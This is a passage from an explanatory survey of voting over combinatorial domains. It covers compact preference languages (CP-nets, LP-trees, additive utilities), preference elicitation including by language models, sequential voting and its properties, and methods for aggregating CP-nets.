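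The tree can also become large. If the order of importance is the same everywhere, 20 issues need only 20 nodes, but a tree that branches at every node needs more than a million. Fargier and Mengin also consider LP-trees that put several issues in one node and rank their combinations directly. A node that contains all the issues can represent any ranking, but it has to list every outcome.

### Adding up numbers

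Giving each outcome a number also makes comparisons easy. Anna's dinner could get 4 points for fish, 2 for the wine she prefers with that main course, and 1 for the dessert she prefers after them. Her favourite dinner gets 7 points, and meat with white wine and cheese gets 0. These totals respect every comparison in her CP-net. They also rank "fish, white, cheese" above "fish, red, fruit", by 6 points to 5, which her tables didn't do.

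*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) proves that every acyclic CP-net has a numerical version like this, with one term for each issue and its parents. *UCP-Networks* (2013) attaches such numbers to the graph, so a program can compare two outcomes by adding their points instead of searching for a series of improvements.

Generalized additive utilities use the same idea without requiring a direction of dependence. They divide the issues into small groups, which may overlap, and add up a score for each group:

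u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ),

where xⱼ is the part of outcome x that belongs to group j. If the groups are {main course, wine} and {wine, dessert}, then

u(fish, white, fruit) = u₁(fish, white) + u₂(white, fruit).

A utility function can be written as a sum of tables, each of which covers a small group of issues and gives a number for every combination of choices on them. For 20 yes-or-no issues grouped into a chain of overlapping pairs, this takes 19 tables with four numbers each, or 76 numbers in all. With large enough groups, the sum can represent any utility function, but a table covering all 20 issues together needs about a million numbers.

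Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* why the scores of overlapping groups are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose u₁ gives fish with white 10 points and fish with red 5. We can subtract 5 points from every combination with white wine in the first table and add 5 to every combination with white wine in the second, then do the opposite for red. Every dinner's total stays the same, but u₁ now gives fish with white 5 points and fish with red 10. So it makes no sense to ask Anna how many points fish with white should get unless we specify the dessert.

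Weighted formulas replace the tables with goals. Each goal is a logical formula with a weight, and the utility of an outcome is

u(x) = the sum of the weights of all formulas that are true of x.

Three goals are enough to reproduce Anna's points:

- "fish", with weight 4
- "white if and only if fish", with weight 2
- "cheese if and only if meat and red", with weight 1

A formula can mention many issues and still be short, so this language avoids huge tables. It can also represent any utility function, using one formula for each outcome if necessary.

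Soft constraints score parts of an outcome too, but they can combine the scores in other ways. In the fuzzy version, an outcome is only as good as its worst part:

pref(x) = the minimum of cⱼ(x) over all constraints j.

Rossi (2015), in *Voting over combinatorial domains*, gives an example in which a day with lunch and a swim is scored by its worst part. Fish with white wine scores 1, fish with red 0.8, meat with red 0.7 and meat with white 0.3. Lunch at one o'clock followed by a swim at two scores 0, and any other combination of times scores 1. A day with lunch at twelve, fish with white wine and a swim at two scores min(1, 1) = 1. A day with lunch at one, meat with white wine and a swim at two scores min(0.3, 0) = 0, and replacing the meat with fish would still leave it at 0. Weighted constraints add up penalties instead, so any improvement changes the total.

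In all these numerical languages, comparing two outcomes is easy. If the numbers are attached to an acyclic CP-net, the forward sweep also finds the best outcome quickly. In the other numerical languages, finding the best outcome is generally NP-hard, because the best choice for one group of issues may be bad for another. The search is easy if the groups are small and connected like a tree. For example, with the groups {main course, wine} and {wine, dessert}, a program can find the best main course and the best dessert for each wine, then pick the wine with the highest total.

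| Language | What it can express | Size | Finding the best outcome | Comparing two outcomes | Asking people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | some partial orders, mostly without trade-offs | small if issues have few parents | easy | NP-hard, easy for some graphs | short conditional questions |
| CP-net with cycles | more partial orders, but may be inconsistent | small if issues have few parents | hard | PSPACE-complete | same questions, but answers may conflict |
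| LP-tree with one issue per node | rankings with strict priorities | small if the tree has few branches | easy | easy | which issue matters most, and which value is better |
| Generalized additive utility | any utility function, given large enough groups | small if groups are small | NP-hard, easy for tree-like groups | easy | needs numbers |
| Weighted formulas | any utility function | small if there are few short goals | NP-hard | easy | goals are easy to state, weights less so |
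| Fuzzy constraints | any ranking, given large enough constraints | small if constraints cover few issues | NP-hard, easy for tree-like constraints | easy | needs scores on a common scale |

The right language depends on what the group needs to compute. Acyclic CP-nets are convenient if it needs only each member's favourite outcome, but LP-trees or numerical scores are better if it needs to hold many head-to-head votes between outcomes.

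### Getting the preferences from people

A program can build a CP-net by asking a user which issues affect each choice and then which value they prefer in each case. Chevaleyre and colleagues consider this easy if the graph is already known and has few arrows. With 20 issues and up to two parents each, it could still take 75 questions after the graph is complete.

Asking for numbers is harder, because few people know what a 7 out of 10 means. A common solution is to ask about gambles instead. If Anna is indifferent between a certain dinner and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her best dinner and a 30 per cent chance of her worst, the certain dinner has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with many issues, she would have to keep long descriptions of whole dinners in mind.

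Braziunas and Boutilier found a way to ask mostly about small parts of an outcome. Suppose the groups are {main course, wine}, {wine, dessert} and {dessert, starter}. When Anna answers questions about the main course and wine, she has to assume a particular dessert, because it shares a group with the wine, but she can ignore the starter. A few questions about complete dinners then put all the groups on the same scale. They also developed a version with simpler questions, in which the user picks one of two options. After each answer, the program chooses the question that should, on average, improve its final recommendation most. It can make a good recommendation without learning the whole utility function, and in a test with 26 issues it was fast enough for a live conversation.

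Programs can also learn preferences from past choices, as reward models for language models do. For LP-trees, Fargier and Mengin describe a method from 2010 that builds the tree from the root down and, at each node, looks for an issue that can go there without contradicting any of the choices. Suppose Anna has chosen fish with white over fish with red, meat with red over meat with white, and fish with white over meat with red. Wine can't be at the root, since white would have to be both better and worse than red. So the program puts the main course there, with fish above meat, and gives each branch its own preference on wine. These three choices are enough for the program to rank all four dinners, but the ranking puts fish with red above meat with red, which Anna never compared.

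With a language model, people can describe their preferences in ordinary sentences. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes having students describe in their own words which university courses they want, then having a language model compare bundles of courses for them. The model is prompted to go through each bundle's courses, the student's preferences for them, and any courses that go well together or make each other redundant. This could save students many tedious comparisons. In the experiments, however, a language model also wrote the students' descriptions, based on artificial utility functions. Real students may forget to mention things that matter to them.

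*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) explores having a language model ask questions, which could bring out some of what people forget. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to suggest what people might care about. The model is shown two options and gives short reasons why different people would choose each one, which must be general enough to apply to other options. Reasons with weights work much like a weighted formula, but people can read and object to them more easily.

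A language model that stands in for a voter also has to recognise when the voter's statements don't settle a question. Anna's statements, for example, don't settle whether she would rather get the wrong wine or the wrong dessert, so the model should ask her. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such unsettled questions in its tests of four models. The tests use complete rankings, rankings with ties and partial orders, from 10 items to 100 or more.

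## When is it safe to vote on one issue after another?

Friends who order dinner together rarely write down tables of preferences. They choose the main course, and once they know what they will be eating, they choose the wine. Sequential voting makes this habit into a procedure:

1. The chair puts the issues in order and picks a voting rule for each.
2. The voters state their preferences on the first issue. The chair applies that issue's rule and announces the result.
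3. The voters do the same for each remaining issue, taking into account all the results so far.

In an example by Lang and Xia, three voters decide two binary issues by majority. Their rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 00 |
| Voter 3 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 11 |

Voters 1 and 2 want 1 on issue 1, whatever happens on issue 2, and voter 3 wants 0. So 1 wins the first vote. Only 11 and 10 are still possible, and voters 2 and 3 prefer 10, so the group chooses 10.

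If the group voted on issue 2 first, voters 2 and 3 would have trouble deciding, because both want 0 on issue 2 if issue 1 is later decided as 1, but 1 if it is decided as 0. Suppose everyone votes optimistically, for the value in their favourite outcome. Voters 1 and 3 then choose 1 on issue 2. Voters 1 and 2 next choose 1 on issue 1, and the result is 11.

### Orders that spare voters the guessing

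A preference is O-legal for a given order O of the issues if the preference on each issue depends only on earlier issues. Formally, for every k, issue Xₖ must be conditionally independent of Xₖ₊₁, …, Xₚ given X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁. In a voter's CP-net, this means every arrow points from an earlier issue to a later one. A profile is O-legal if all its voters have O-legal preferences for the same order.

With such a profile, every voter has a clear answer to every question. When the chair asks Anna about wine, she already knows the main course, and her preference on wine depends on nothing else. She also needs to use only the row of her table that applies. An issue that depends on all the others has a huge table, but if the group votes on it last, each voter still gives just one answer on that issue.

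The voters' graphs can differ. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) combines all the voters' arrows in one graph. If this graph has no cycle, at least one order is legal for everyone. If several orders are legal, they all lead to the same outcome, because each issue comes after the issues it depends on, so the voters face the same questions. If there is a cycle, the group can treat the issues in it as a single issue, but the voters then have to rank all combinations of those issues' values.

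Voting honestly can still leave a voter with a worse outcome. In the example, voter 1's honest vote helps 1 win on issue 1, and the final outcome is 10, voter 1's third choice. If 0 had won, all three voters would have chosen 1 on issue 2, and the outcome would have been 01, voter 1's second choice. O-legality ensures that voters know what they want with all else equal, but the first result can change how other people vote later.

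How much weaker is O-legality than separability? Suppose the friends choose between fish and meat, and then from k wines. A ranking is legal for this order if it puts fish above meat with every wine, or meat above fish with every wine. Each of these k comparisons goes either way in half of all rankings, independently of the others, so the number of legal rankings is

2 × (2k)!/2^k.

Lang and Xia show that with k wines, at most 2 × (k!)² rankings are separable. For large k, there are therefore at least about 2^k/√(πk) times as many legal rankings as separable ones. With two wines, 12 of the 24 possible rankings are legal for this order and 8 are separable. With ten wines, there are at least 180 times as many legal rankings as separable ones.

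They are still a tiny part of all rankings. In *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2008) proved that with p binary issues, the share of rankings that are legal for any order at all is at most

p!/2^(2^(p−2)).

This is about 1.1 per cent for six issues and less than one in 10^70 for ten. However, Lang and Xia expect real voters to agree often about which issues depend on which. For example, members of an association may all want to know who the president is before they choose a vice-president. But the guarantee no longer holds if even one voter has a different order in mind.

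### What the whole procedure inherits

If each issue has a good voting rule, is the whole procedure good too? Lang and Xia answered this question for several properties on O-legal profiles:

| Property | Meaning | If every issue's rule has it, does the whole procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | it makes no difference who cast which ballot | yes |
| Reinforcement | two groups that choose the same outcome separately also choose it together | yes |
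| Condorcet consistency | a Condorcet winner wins if there is one | yes |
| Participation | nobody does better by staying at home | no |
| Neutrality | renaming the alternatives changes only the names | no |
| Pareto efficiency | a Pareto-dominated alternative never wins | no |

The proof for reinforcement follows the votes in order. Suppose two groups of friends would each choose fish with white wine. Both groups choose fish in the first vote, and the rule for main courses satisfies reinforcement, so the combined group also chooses fish. The chair then asks everyone which wine they want with fish. Each group chose white when asked this separately, so the combined group chooses white for the same reason. The same argument works for any number of further issues.

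The proof for Condorcet winners uses O-legality more directly. If fish with white is the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers it to meat with white. Since nobody's preference on the main course depends on the wine, the same majority votes for fish. A majority also prefers fish with white to fish with red, so white wins the second vote. However, a sequential winner need not be a Condorcet winner. In the three-voter example, 10 wins although two of the three voters prefer 01.

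Participation can fail even in a small election. The following dinner has the same structure as an example by Lang and Xia:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends 1 and 2 | fish, white | fish, red | meat, red | meat, white | pasta, red | pasta, white |
| Friend 3 | meat, white | pasta, white | fish, white | meat, red | pasta, red | fish, red |

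The friends choose the main course first, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 0 for third, and then choose the wine by majority. If friend 3 stays home, the other two order fish with white. If friend 3 comes, meat beats fish by 7 points to 6, and the other two then outvote friend 3 and order red, although friend 3 would have preferred the fish with white.

Sequential voting can be inefficient even when all preferences are separable, because it then gives the same result as simultaneous voting, which, as we have seen, can choose a Pareto-dominated outcome. *A dichotomy theorem on the existence of efficient or neutral sequential voting correspondences* (Xia and Lang, 2009) shows that even when ties are allowed, the only efficient sequential rules are dictatorships and the rule under which all outcomes always tie, unless there are just two binary issues. In that case, sequential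 majority voting is both efficient and neutral.

Monotonicity, which means that a winner never loses because a voter moves it up, depends only on the rule for the last issue. Suppose voters choose a main course and then a wine. To switch from meat to fish while keeping an O-legal preference, a voter has to reverse two comparisons, one with white wine and one with red. No single dinner appears in both, so moving one dinner up the ranking can change only the voter's preference on the last issue, the wine.

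### When everyone agrees on what matters most

Voters have lexicographic preferences if they compare two outcomes by the most important issue on which the outcomes differ. Suppose an odd number of voters have such preferences over binary issues and rank the issues in the same order of importance. They may disagree about which value of each issue is better, and a voter's preferred value may depend on the values of more important issues.

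Any two different outcomes x and y first differ, in this order, on some issue k. Every voter prefers the outcome whose value on issue k they consider better, given the values x and y share on all earlier issues. The majority therefore prefers x to y exactly when it prefers x's value on issue k given those shared values. This means the group compares outcomes as a single lexicographic voter would, with the majority's favourite value in each situation. Since a lexicographic voter has a complete ranking without cycles, so does the group.

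Suppose three friends all care more about the main course than the wine. The first wants fish and always prefers white. The second wants fish and always prefers red. The third wants meat, but prefers white with fish and red with meat. Majorities prefer fish to meat, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. The group therefore ranks fish with white first, then fish with red, then meat with red, and meat with white last. This is Anna's ranking, although none of the three friends shares it.

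This majority ranking satisfies unanimity and independence, and it has no dictator when there are at least three voters, because the others can outvote any one of them. As with single-peaked preferences, this doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem. The sequential winner is at the top of the ranking, so it is the Condorcet winner, as Lang (2006) showed in *Vote and aggregation in combinatorial domains with structured preferences*.

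The issues must be binary because, with three main courses, the first vote can produce a Condorcet cycle. Lang also proved a version of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more values each. If the group's preference must have the same dependencies as the voters' preferences, and must satisfy unanimity and independence within each row of the tables, then each row has its own dictator. One friend might decide the main course, another the wine with fish, and a third the wine with meat.

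### How bad the winner can be

Few groups have such orderly preferences, and without them the sequential winner can be very unpopular. In *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, Conitzer and Xia (2012) studied the worst cases for binary issues and an odd number of voters, at least 2p + 1. With ten issues, the winner can be among every voter's 65 least preferred of the 1,024 outcomes, even if all preferences are separable.

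When majorities decide ten issues one at a time, at least one voter must rank 63 or more outcomes below the winner. Each issue goes the way a majority wants, so at least one voter gets their way on six or more of the ten. A voter who gets their way on j issues ranks at least 2^j − 1 outcomes below the winner, which is 63 when j = 6, because reversing any one or more of those j results gives an outcome the voter likes less.

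Conitzer and Xia also compared the sequential winner with the winners under other rules. The Borda winner's score can exceed the sequential winner's by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of outcomes. In head-to-head votes with p issues, the sequential winner always beats the p outcomes that differ from it on one issue, but it may beat no others. With ten issues, it may therefore win only 10 of its 1,023 contests, while the Copeland winner always wins at least 512.

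These gaps grow at the same rate for O-legal and separable preferences, so in this respect sequential voting with O-legal preferences is no riskier than simultaneous voting with separable ones. The gaps are much smaller if voters have lexicographic preferences and share an order of importance. The sequential winner then also wins under Copeland's rule, and for large m the Borda winner's score is at most about 1.5 times the sequential winner's Borda score.

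### When no order suits everyone

Without O-legality, some voters have to vote on an issue while guessing how a later one will turn out. In the town deciding on a pool and a tennis court, optimistic voters build only the one they vote on first. A chair who knows this can choose which one gets built by setting the order.

Both results are better than building both, which was the outcome of simultaneous voting. When the voters reach the last issue, they know all the other results, so a majority vote at that point can't choose an outcome that loses to every other. But this is a weak guarantee when there are more issues. Lang and Xia give an example with three issues, shown here for three voters:

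| | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 110, 000, four others, 101, 111 |
| Voter 2 | 101, 000, four others, 111, 110 |
| Voter 3 | 011, 000, 010, 001, 111, 110, 100, 101 |

If the voters are optimistic, voters 1 and 2 choose 1 on the first issue, voters 1 and 3 choose 1 on the second, and voters 2 and 3 choose 1 on the third. The result is 111, although all three voters rank 000 second and prefer any outcome with 0 on the first issue to 111.

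A chair who wants a particular outcome may struggle to find an order of votes that produces it. Researchers have shown that finding such an order is NP-hard under most of the assumptions they considered about how people vote. However, five issues have only 120 possible orders, so a chair with a computer and good information about the voters could try them all.

Sometimes the issues come up at different times, so nobody has to choose an order. Otherwise, the group can vote on the order. *Aggregating Dependency Graphs into Voting Agendas in Multi-Issue Elections* (Airiau, Endriss and colleagues, 2011) proposes that each voter report a graph of which issues depend on which, and that the group merge these graphs into one without cycles. The group could pick the acyclic graph that differs least from the reports in total, much as Kemeny's rule does with rankings. If four friends want to know the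 main course before they choose the wine, and a fifth wants to know the wine first, the group votes on the main course first.

The reports are fairly short, since ten issues have only 90 possible arrows, but the fifth friend still has to guess. In a talk on the proposal, Endriss (2011) listed how to model voters in this position among the open questions.

### Letting a program look ahead

If voters have scored parts of the outcome using soft constraints, a program can do the guessing for them. *Multi-Agent Soft Constraint Aggregation via Sequential Voting* (Dalla Pozza, Pini and colleagues, 2011) describes a procedure that works for any order of the issues. For each value of the current issue, the program calculates the highest score the voter could still get from a complete outcome with that value, then votes according to these scores. This is optimistic voting again, but the program can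 take every constraint into account, and can do so quickly if the constraints form a tree.

Suppose seven friends are planning a trip, choosing the city first and then the month. They use approval voting, in which each voter can support several options and the one with the most support wins. Each friend's program approves every option that still allows the highest possible score. The scores, adapted from an example by Dalla Pozza and colleagues, are:

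| | Athens, April | Athens, May | Berlin, April | Berlin, May | One other trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – |
| Friends 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Friends 6 and 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Friends 3 to 7 each have a different city and month for their other trip, and all remaining trips score 0. Athens gets five approvals and Berlin two. Once Athens is chosen, five friends approve May and two approve April, so the group goes to Athens in May. Approval voting on complete trips would give the same result.

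Now suppose friends 1 and 2 swap their scores for Athens in April and Berlin in May. Berlin gets four approvals and Athens three, and the group then chooses April. The winner changes from Athens in May to Berlin in April, although nobody has changed their score for either of these two trips. The procedure therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though Dalla Pozza and colleagues show that approval voting on a single issue satisfies their version of it.

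In their experiments, sequential voting took much less time than voting on complete outcomes, and the winners satisfied the voters just as well, whatever the order of the issues. But the order can still decide who gets their favourite, even when it makes little difference to overall satisfaction. In the town, voting on the pool first gives voters 1 and 2 their first choice and voters 3 and 4 their second, while voting on the court first does the reverse.

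## Can whole conditional preferences be combined without listing the outcomes?

When no order of the issues suits everyone, sequential voting forces at least one voter to guess how a later issue will be decided. Voters can avoid this by submitting complete compact ballots before the group decides anything, because the ballots cover every case. A program then has to find the winner, preferably without expanding the ballots into full rankings.

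### Filling in a ranking from one favourite

The shortest such ballot names a single favourite outcome. A program can turn it into a ranking by assuming that the voter prefers outcomes that differ from the favourite on fewer issues. A voter whose favourite is 111 would then rank 110, 101 and 011 equal second, followed by 100, 010 and 001, also tied, and 000 last.

Minimising the total distance to all the voters' favourites leads back to counting votes on each issue separately. Minimax approval voting, which Brams and colleagues proposed in 2007, minimises the largest distance to any voter instead. In an example by Lang and Xia, four voters fill two seats from candidates A, B, C and D. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the distance is the number of candidates on whom the ballot and the committee differ:

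| Committee | Voter 1 (A, B, C) | Voter 2 (A, B, D) | Voters 3 and 4 (A, C) | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 each | 6 | 2 |
| A, C | 1 | 3 | 0 each | 4 | 3 |
| A, D | 3 | 1 | 2 each | 8 | 3 |
| B, C | 1 | 3 | 2 each | 8 | 3 |
| B, D | 3 | 1 | 4 each | 12 | 4 |
| C, D | 3 | 3 | 2 each | 10 | 3 |

A and C have the lowest total distance from the voters, but minimax elects A and B because A and C are too far from voter 2. If a thousand more people voted for A and C, the largest distances would stay the same, so A and B would still win. Lang and Xia therefore think the rule makes sense only for small groups.

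Finding the minimax committee is NP-hard, but it is easy to get within three times the optimum. One way is to take any voter's ballot and add or remove as few names as possible to reach the right size. If the best committee differs from every ballot by at most r names, this resizing takes at most r changes. The original ballot differs from any other voter's by at most 2r names, so the resized one differs by at most 3r. A method from 2010 guarantees a committee within twice the optimum.

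Voters can also state a condition instead of a favourite. Belief merging, a technique from logic, measures the distance from an outcome to the nearest one that meets the condition. Both matching dinners would be at distance 0 for Ben, who only wants the wine to match the main course. Researchers still fill in rankings by similarity. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) does this for three managers, who each have a favourite set of strategic initiatives, to measure how far they agree on any other set.

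The assumption behind this doesn't fit Anna's preferences. Her least favourite dinner is meat with white wine, but the program would rank meat with red last because it differs from her favourite, fish with white, on both issues.

### Letting CP-nets vote on pairs

A CP-net records Anna's conditions. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004), in *mCP nets*, proposed keeping every voter's CP-net and consulting all of them whenever the program compares two outcomes. Each net may favour one outcome or leave the two incomparable. The following ballots are adapted from an example by Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*:

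| Voter | Statements | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | fish over meat; white with fish, red with meat | fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white |
| Friend 2 | red over white; meat with red, fish with white | meat-red, fish-red, fish-white, meat-white |
| Friend 3 | fish over meat; white over red | fish-white, then fish-red and meat-white (incomparable), then meat-red |
| Friend 4 | meat over fish; white over red | meat-white, then fish-white and meat-red (incomparable), then fish-red |

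Rossi and colleagues defined several ways to count the answers. Four of them give different results here:

- Pareto: x beats y if every voter prefers x. No dinner beats any other.
- Majority: x beats y if more than half of the voters prefer x. Fish-white beats fish-red and meat-white by three to one, but only two of the four friends prefer it to meat-red. Both fish-white and meat-red are therefore unbeaten.
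- Max: x beats y if the voters who prefer x outnumber those who prefer y, and also outnumber those who can't compare the two. Fish-white now beats meat-red, with two friends for it, one against and one undecided, so it beats every other dinner.
- Rank: a voter's rank for an outcome is the smallest number of one-issue improvements that lead from it to the voter's favourite, and the lowest total wins. Fish-white and meat-white tie with 3 each.

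Meat-white ties for first place under rank even though Anna and friend 2 both like it least. This happens because an outcome's rank is the number of issues on which it differs from the voter's favourite, at least for binary issues and a CP-net without cycles. Each improvement changes one issue, so reaching the favourite takes at least as many steps as there are differences. A forward sweep changes each issue at most once, so it takes no more steps than that.

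Malizia (2018) points out in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* that a rank winner therefore has, on every issue, the most common value among the voters' favourites. Simultaneous voting produces the same result when everyone votes optimistically. The voters submitted all their conditions, but the method uses them only to find each voter's favourite.

The result can be as bad as in simultaneous voting. Suppose three neighbours decide on three building projects. Each objects to a different project and wants the other two only if that one is dropped. Their favourites are 110, 101 and 011, so the rank winner is 111, which builds all three. But every neighbour's CP-net puts 000, which builds none, above 111. Starting from 111, each neighbour sees an improvement at every step when the two projects they want only conditionally are dropped, followed by the one they always object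 to. This contradicts a claim by Rossi and colleagues that a rank winner is never Pareto-dominated.

They also claimed that an unbeaten outcome always exists under majority and max, since two outcomes can't beat each other. But longer cycles are possible. Keep Anna, and replace the others with these two friends:

- One wants meat rather than fish, but agrees with Anna about which wine goes with each.
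- The other always wants white rather than red, but wants meat with white and fish with red.

Fish-white beats fish-red, which beats meat-red, which beats meat-white, which beats fish-white. Every dinner loses to another by at least two votes to one.

### How hard the questions are

Even one voter's CP-net can make it hard to compare two outcomes. How much harder does it get with a group? Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) answered this for Pareto and majority in an earlier paper with the same main title, and their 2022 paper covers max and rank. The table assumes binary issues and CP-nets without cycles, with a limited number of paths between issues:

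| Question | Pareto | Majority | Max | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does x beat y? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial |
| Is x unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial |
| Is there an unbeaten outcome? | always | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₃ᴾ-complete | always |
| Does x beat all others? | polynomial | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial |
| Does any outcome beat all others? | polynomial | Π₂ᴾ-hard | Π₂ᴾ-hard | polynomial |

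A question is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a series of improvements from y to x for each voter in a majority proves that a majority prefers x to y. A question is in co-NP if every no answer has such a proof. Whether x is unbeaten is one such question, since a single outcome that beats x proves that the answer is no.

A Σ₂ᴾ problem is to decide whether something exists that survives every challenge, such as an outcome that no other outcome beats. A program could guess such an outcome, but checking the guess would mean solving a co-NP problem. Π₂ᴾ problems are the same with the yes and no answers swapped, and Σ₃ᴾ problems add another layer of challenges. Θ₂ᴾ problems are much closer to NP because they need only a few calls to a program that solves NP problems.

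Max is harder than majority because it requires an exact count. To show that the supporters of x are the largest group, a program must count the voters who can't compare the two outcomes and show for each that no series of improvements exists. Eight voters are enough to give the existence question the complexity listed in the table.

Some questions are easy to answer under Pareto because one outcome beats another only if every voter prefers it. Any voter's favourite is unbeaten, so an unbeaten outcome always exists. An outcome beats all others only if it is everyone's favourite, so a program can check for one by finding each voter's favourite and seeing whether they are all the same.

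These results describe the worst case as the number of issues grows. With ten binary issues, a program can list all 1,024 outcomes itself, so the voters don't have to. It can then record each voter's 5,120 comparisons between outcomes that differ on one issue, and use them to answer every question in the table. With 20 issues there are about 550 billion pairs of outcomes, and with 30 the program needs a better method.

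### Merging the ballots into one

Instead of asking the CP-nets about every pair, Xia and colleagues proposed combining them into a single CP-net. For each issue, and each way of settling the others, the majority decides which value the merged net prefers. The voters' nets may have cycles, and they don't have to share an order. Here is an example by Lang and Xia, retold as a vote on a swimming pool and a tennis court:

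| | Wants a pool? | Wants a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | no | only without the pool |
| Voter 2 | only without the court | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | yes |
| Merged | only without the court | only without the pool |

"Pool only" and "court only" each beat "neither" and "both", the two outcomes that differ from them on one issue. Xia and colleagues call such an outcome a local Condorcet winner. Others call it a hypercubewise Condorcet winner, because outcomes that differ on one issue are neighbouring corners of a cube with one dimension per issue.

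Every Condorcet winner is a local winner, but the reverse isn't always true. The merged net doesn't compare "pool only" with "court only", since they differ on both issues. Voter 1 prefers the court and voter 2 prefers the pool. Voter 3's CP-net leaves the two incomparable, so the ballots don't show which would win. If voter 3 prefers the pool, "pool only" is the Condorcet winner and "court only" is just a local winner.

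A local winner can be much worse than that. Suppose three colleagues are deciding whether to move their files, calendars and email to a new provider. Each cares about a different one of the three, wants to move it in any case, and wants the other two to be with the same provider as that one. All three would most like to move everything. But if they consider one change at a time, only one colleague supports moving the files alone, and the same is true of the calendars and the email. So moving nothing and moving everything are both local winners. These preferences are a simplified version of an example that Xia et al. use to show that merging can violate reinforcement, because the outcome that all three voters would choose on their own is no longer the only winner when they vote together.

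If the issues are binary, the number of voters is odd, and one order of the issues is legal for every voter, the merged net has no cycles and exactly one local winner. Sequential voting would choose the same outcome. In general, there may be several local winners or none.

In *Hypercubewise Preference Aggregation in Multi-Issue Domains*, Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2011) studied how often a local winner exists when CP-nets are drawn uniformly at random. With an odd number of voters, each outcome beats each of its p neighbours with probability 1/2, so it is a local winner with probability 1/2^p. There are 2^p outcomes, so the expected number of local winners is exactly 1. They proved that the probability of at least one local winner is never below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, and confirmed this in simulations.

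With two issues, the probability that a local winner exists is 87.5 per cent, because only 2 of the 16 possible merged nets produce a cycle. But in a typical random CP-net, every issue depends on all the others. Real preferences probably have fewer dependencies, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a real group would find a local winner.

If there is no local winner, the group can widen its choice to the Schwartz set. Each majority preference between neighbours can be drawn as an arrow from the better outcome to the worse. The Schwartz set consists of clusters of outcomes that can all reach each other along the arrows, where no arrow enters the cluster from outside. In the dinner cycle from earlier, it contains all four dinners, so it doesn't narrow the friends' choice.

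Checking whether an outcome belongs to this set is PSPACE-complete. The check gets easier if the issues fall into blocks, with each block depending only on itself and earlier blocks, because the program can then solve one block at a time. Conitzer and colleagues also adapted Copeland's and Kemeny's rules to merged CP-nets.

### Finding winners with a solver

A program can look for local winners without examining the outcomes one by one. For each issue, it writes a condition requiring the value that the majority prefers, given the values chosen for the other issues. For the pool and the court, the conditions are "pool if and only if no court" and "court if and only if no pool". A SAT solver then searches for outcomes that meet all the conditions. Here it finds two, "pool only" and "court only".

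Li, Vo and Kowalczyk built such a program in *Majority-Rule-Based Preference Aggregation on Multi-Attribute Domains with CP-Nets* (2011) and found it several orders of magnitude faster than brute force when there were many issues. They tested it on thousands of random profiles with 5 or 15 voters. The largest tests had 11 binary issues, or 2,048 outcomes, so these tests don't show how well the method would work with 30 issues.

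The solver can count the voters' preferences as it goes, which helps because writing out the merged net may be impossible. Suppose 21 friends are choosing a dessert, and each friend's preference depends on a different one of 21 earlier issues. Each ballot needs only two rows for dessert, so the 21 ballots need 42 rows in total. But the majority's preference depends on all 21 issues, so the merged table has 2^21 rows, or about two million.

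A group that wants a short merged CP-net may have to accept an approximation. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, measure the disagreement between two CP-nets by counting the neighbouring pairs of outcomes that the nets order differently. The best merged net has the smallest total disagreement with the voters' nets, much as in Kemeny's rule.

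Copying the best voter's table for each issue always gives less than twice the smallest possible disagreement, for the same reason as with rankings. Suppose one friend wants cheese exactly when the main course is meat, another when the wine is red, and a third when the starter is soup. The best merged table chooses cheese when at least two of these conditions hold. It disagrees with exactly one friend in six of the eight cases and with nobody in the other two, for a total of 6. Copying any one friend's table gives a total of 8, because it disagrees with each of the other two friends in four cases. Copying therefore gives 4/3 of the smallest possible disagreement here, and Ali and colleagues proved that it never gives more than this ratio when the ballots meet a symmetry condition.

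Ali and colleagues also found a better method. For each voter's set of parents, it calculates the best table that uses only those parents, and then it keeps the best of these tables. The result is never worse than copying a ballot. In one family of examples, this method finds the optimum, while copying gives a result arbitrarily close to twice the optimum. But in the cheese example it does no better than copying. They left open whether it always stays within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

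Cornelio, Grandi and colleagues instead represent a group's CP-nets with one probabilistic CP-net, so that the merged net can express conflicting preferences rather than only the majority's.

### Using priorities and points

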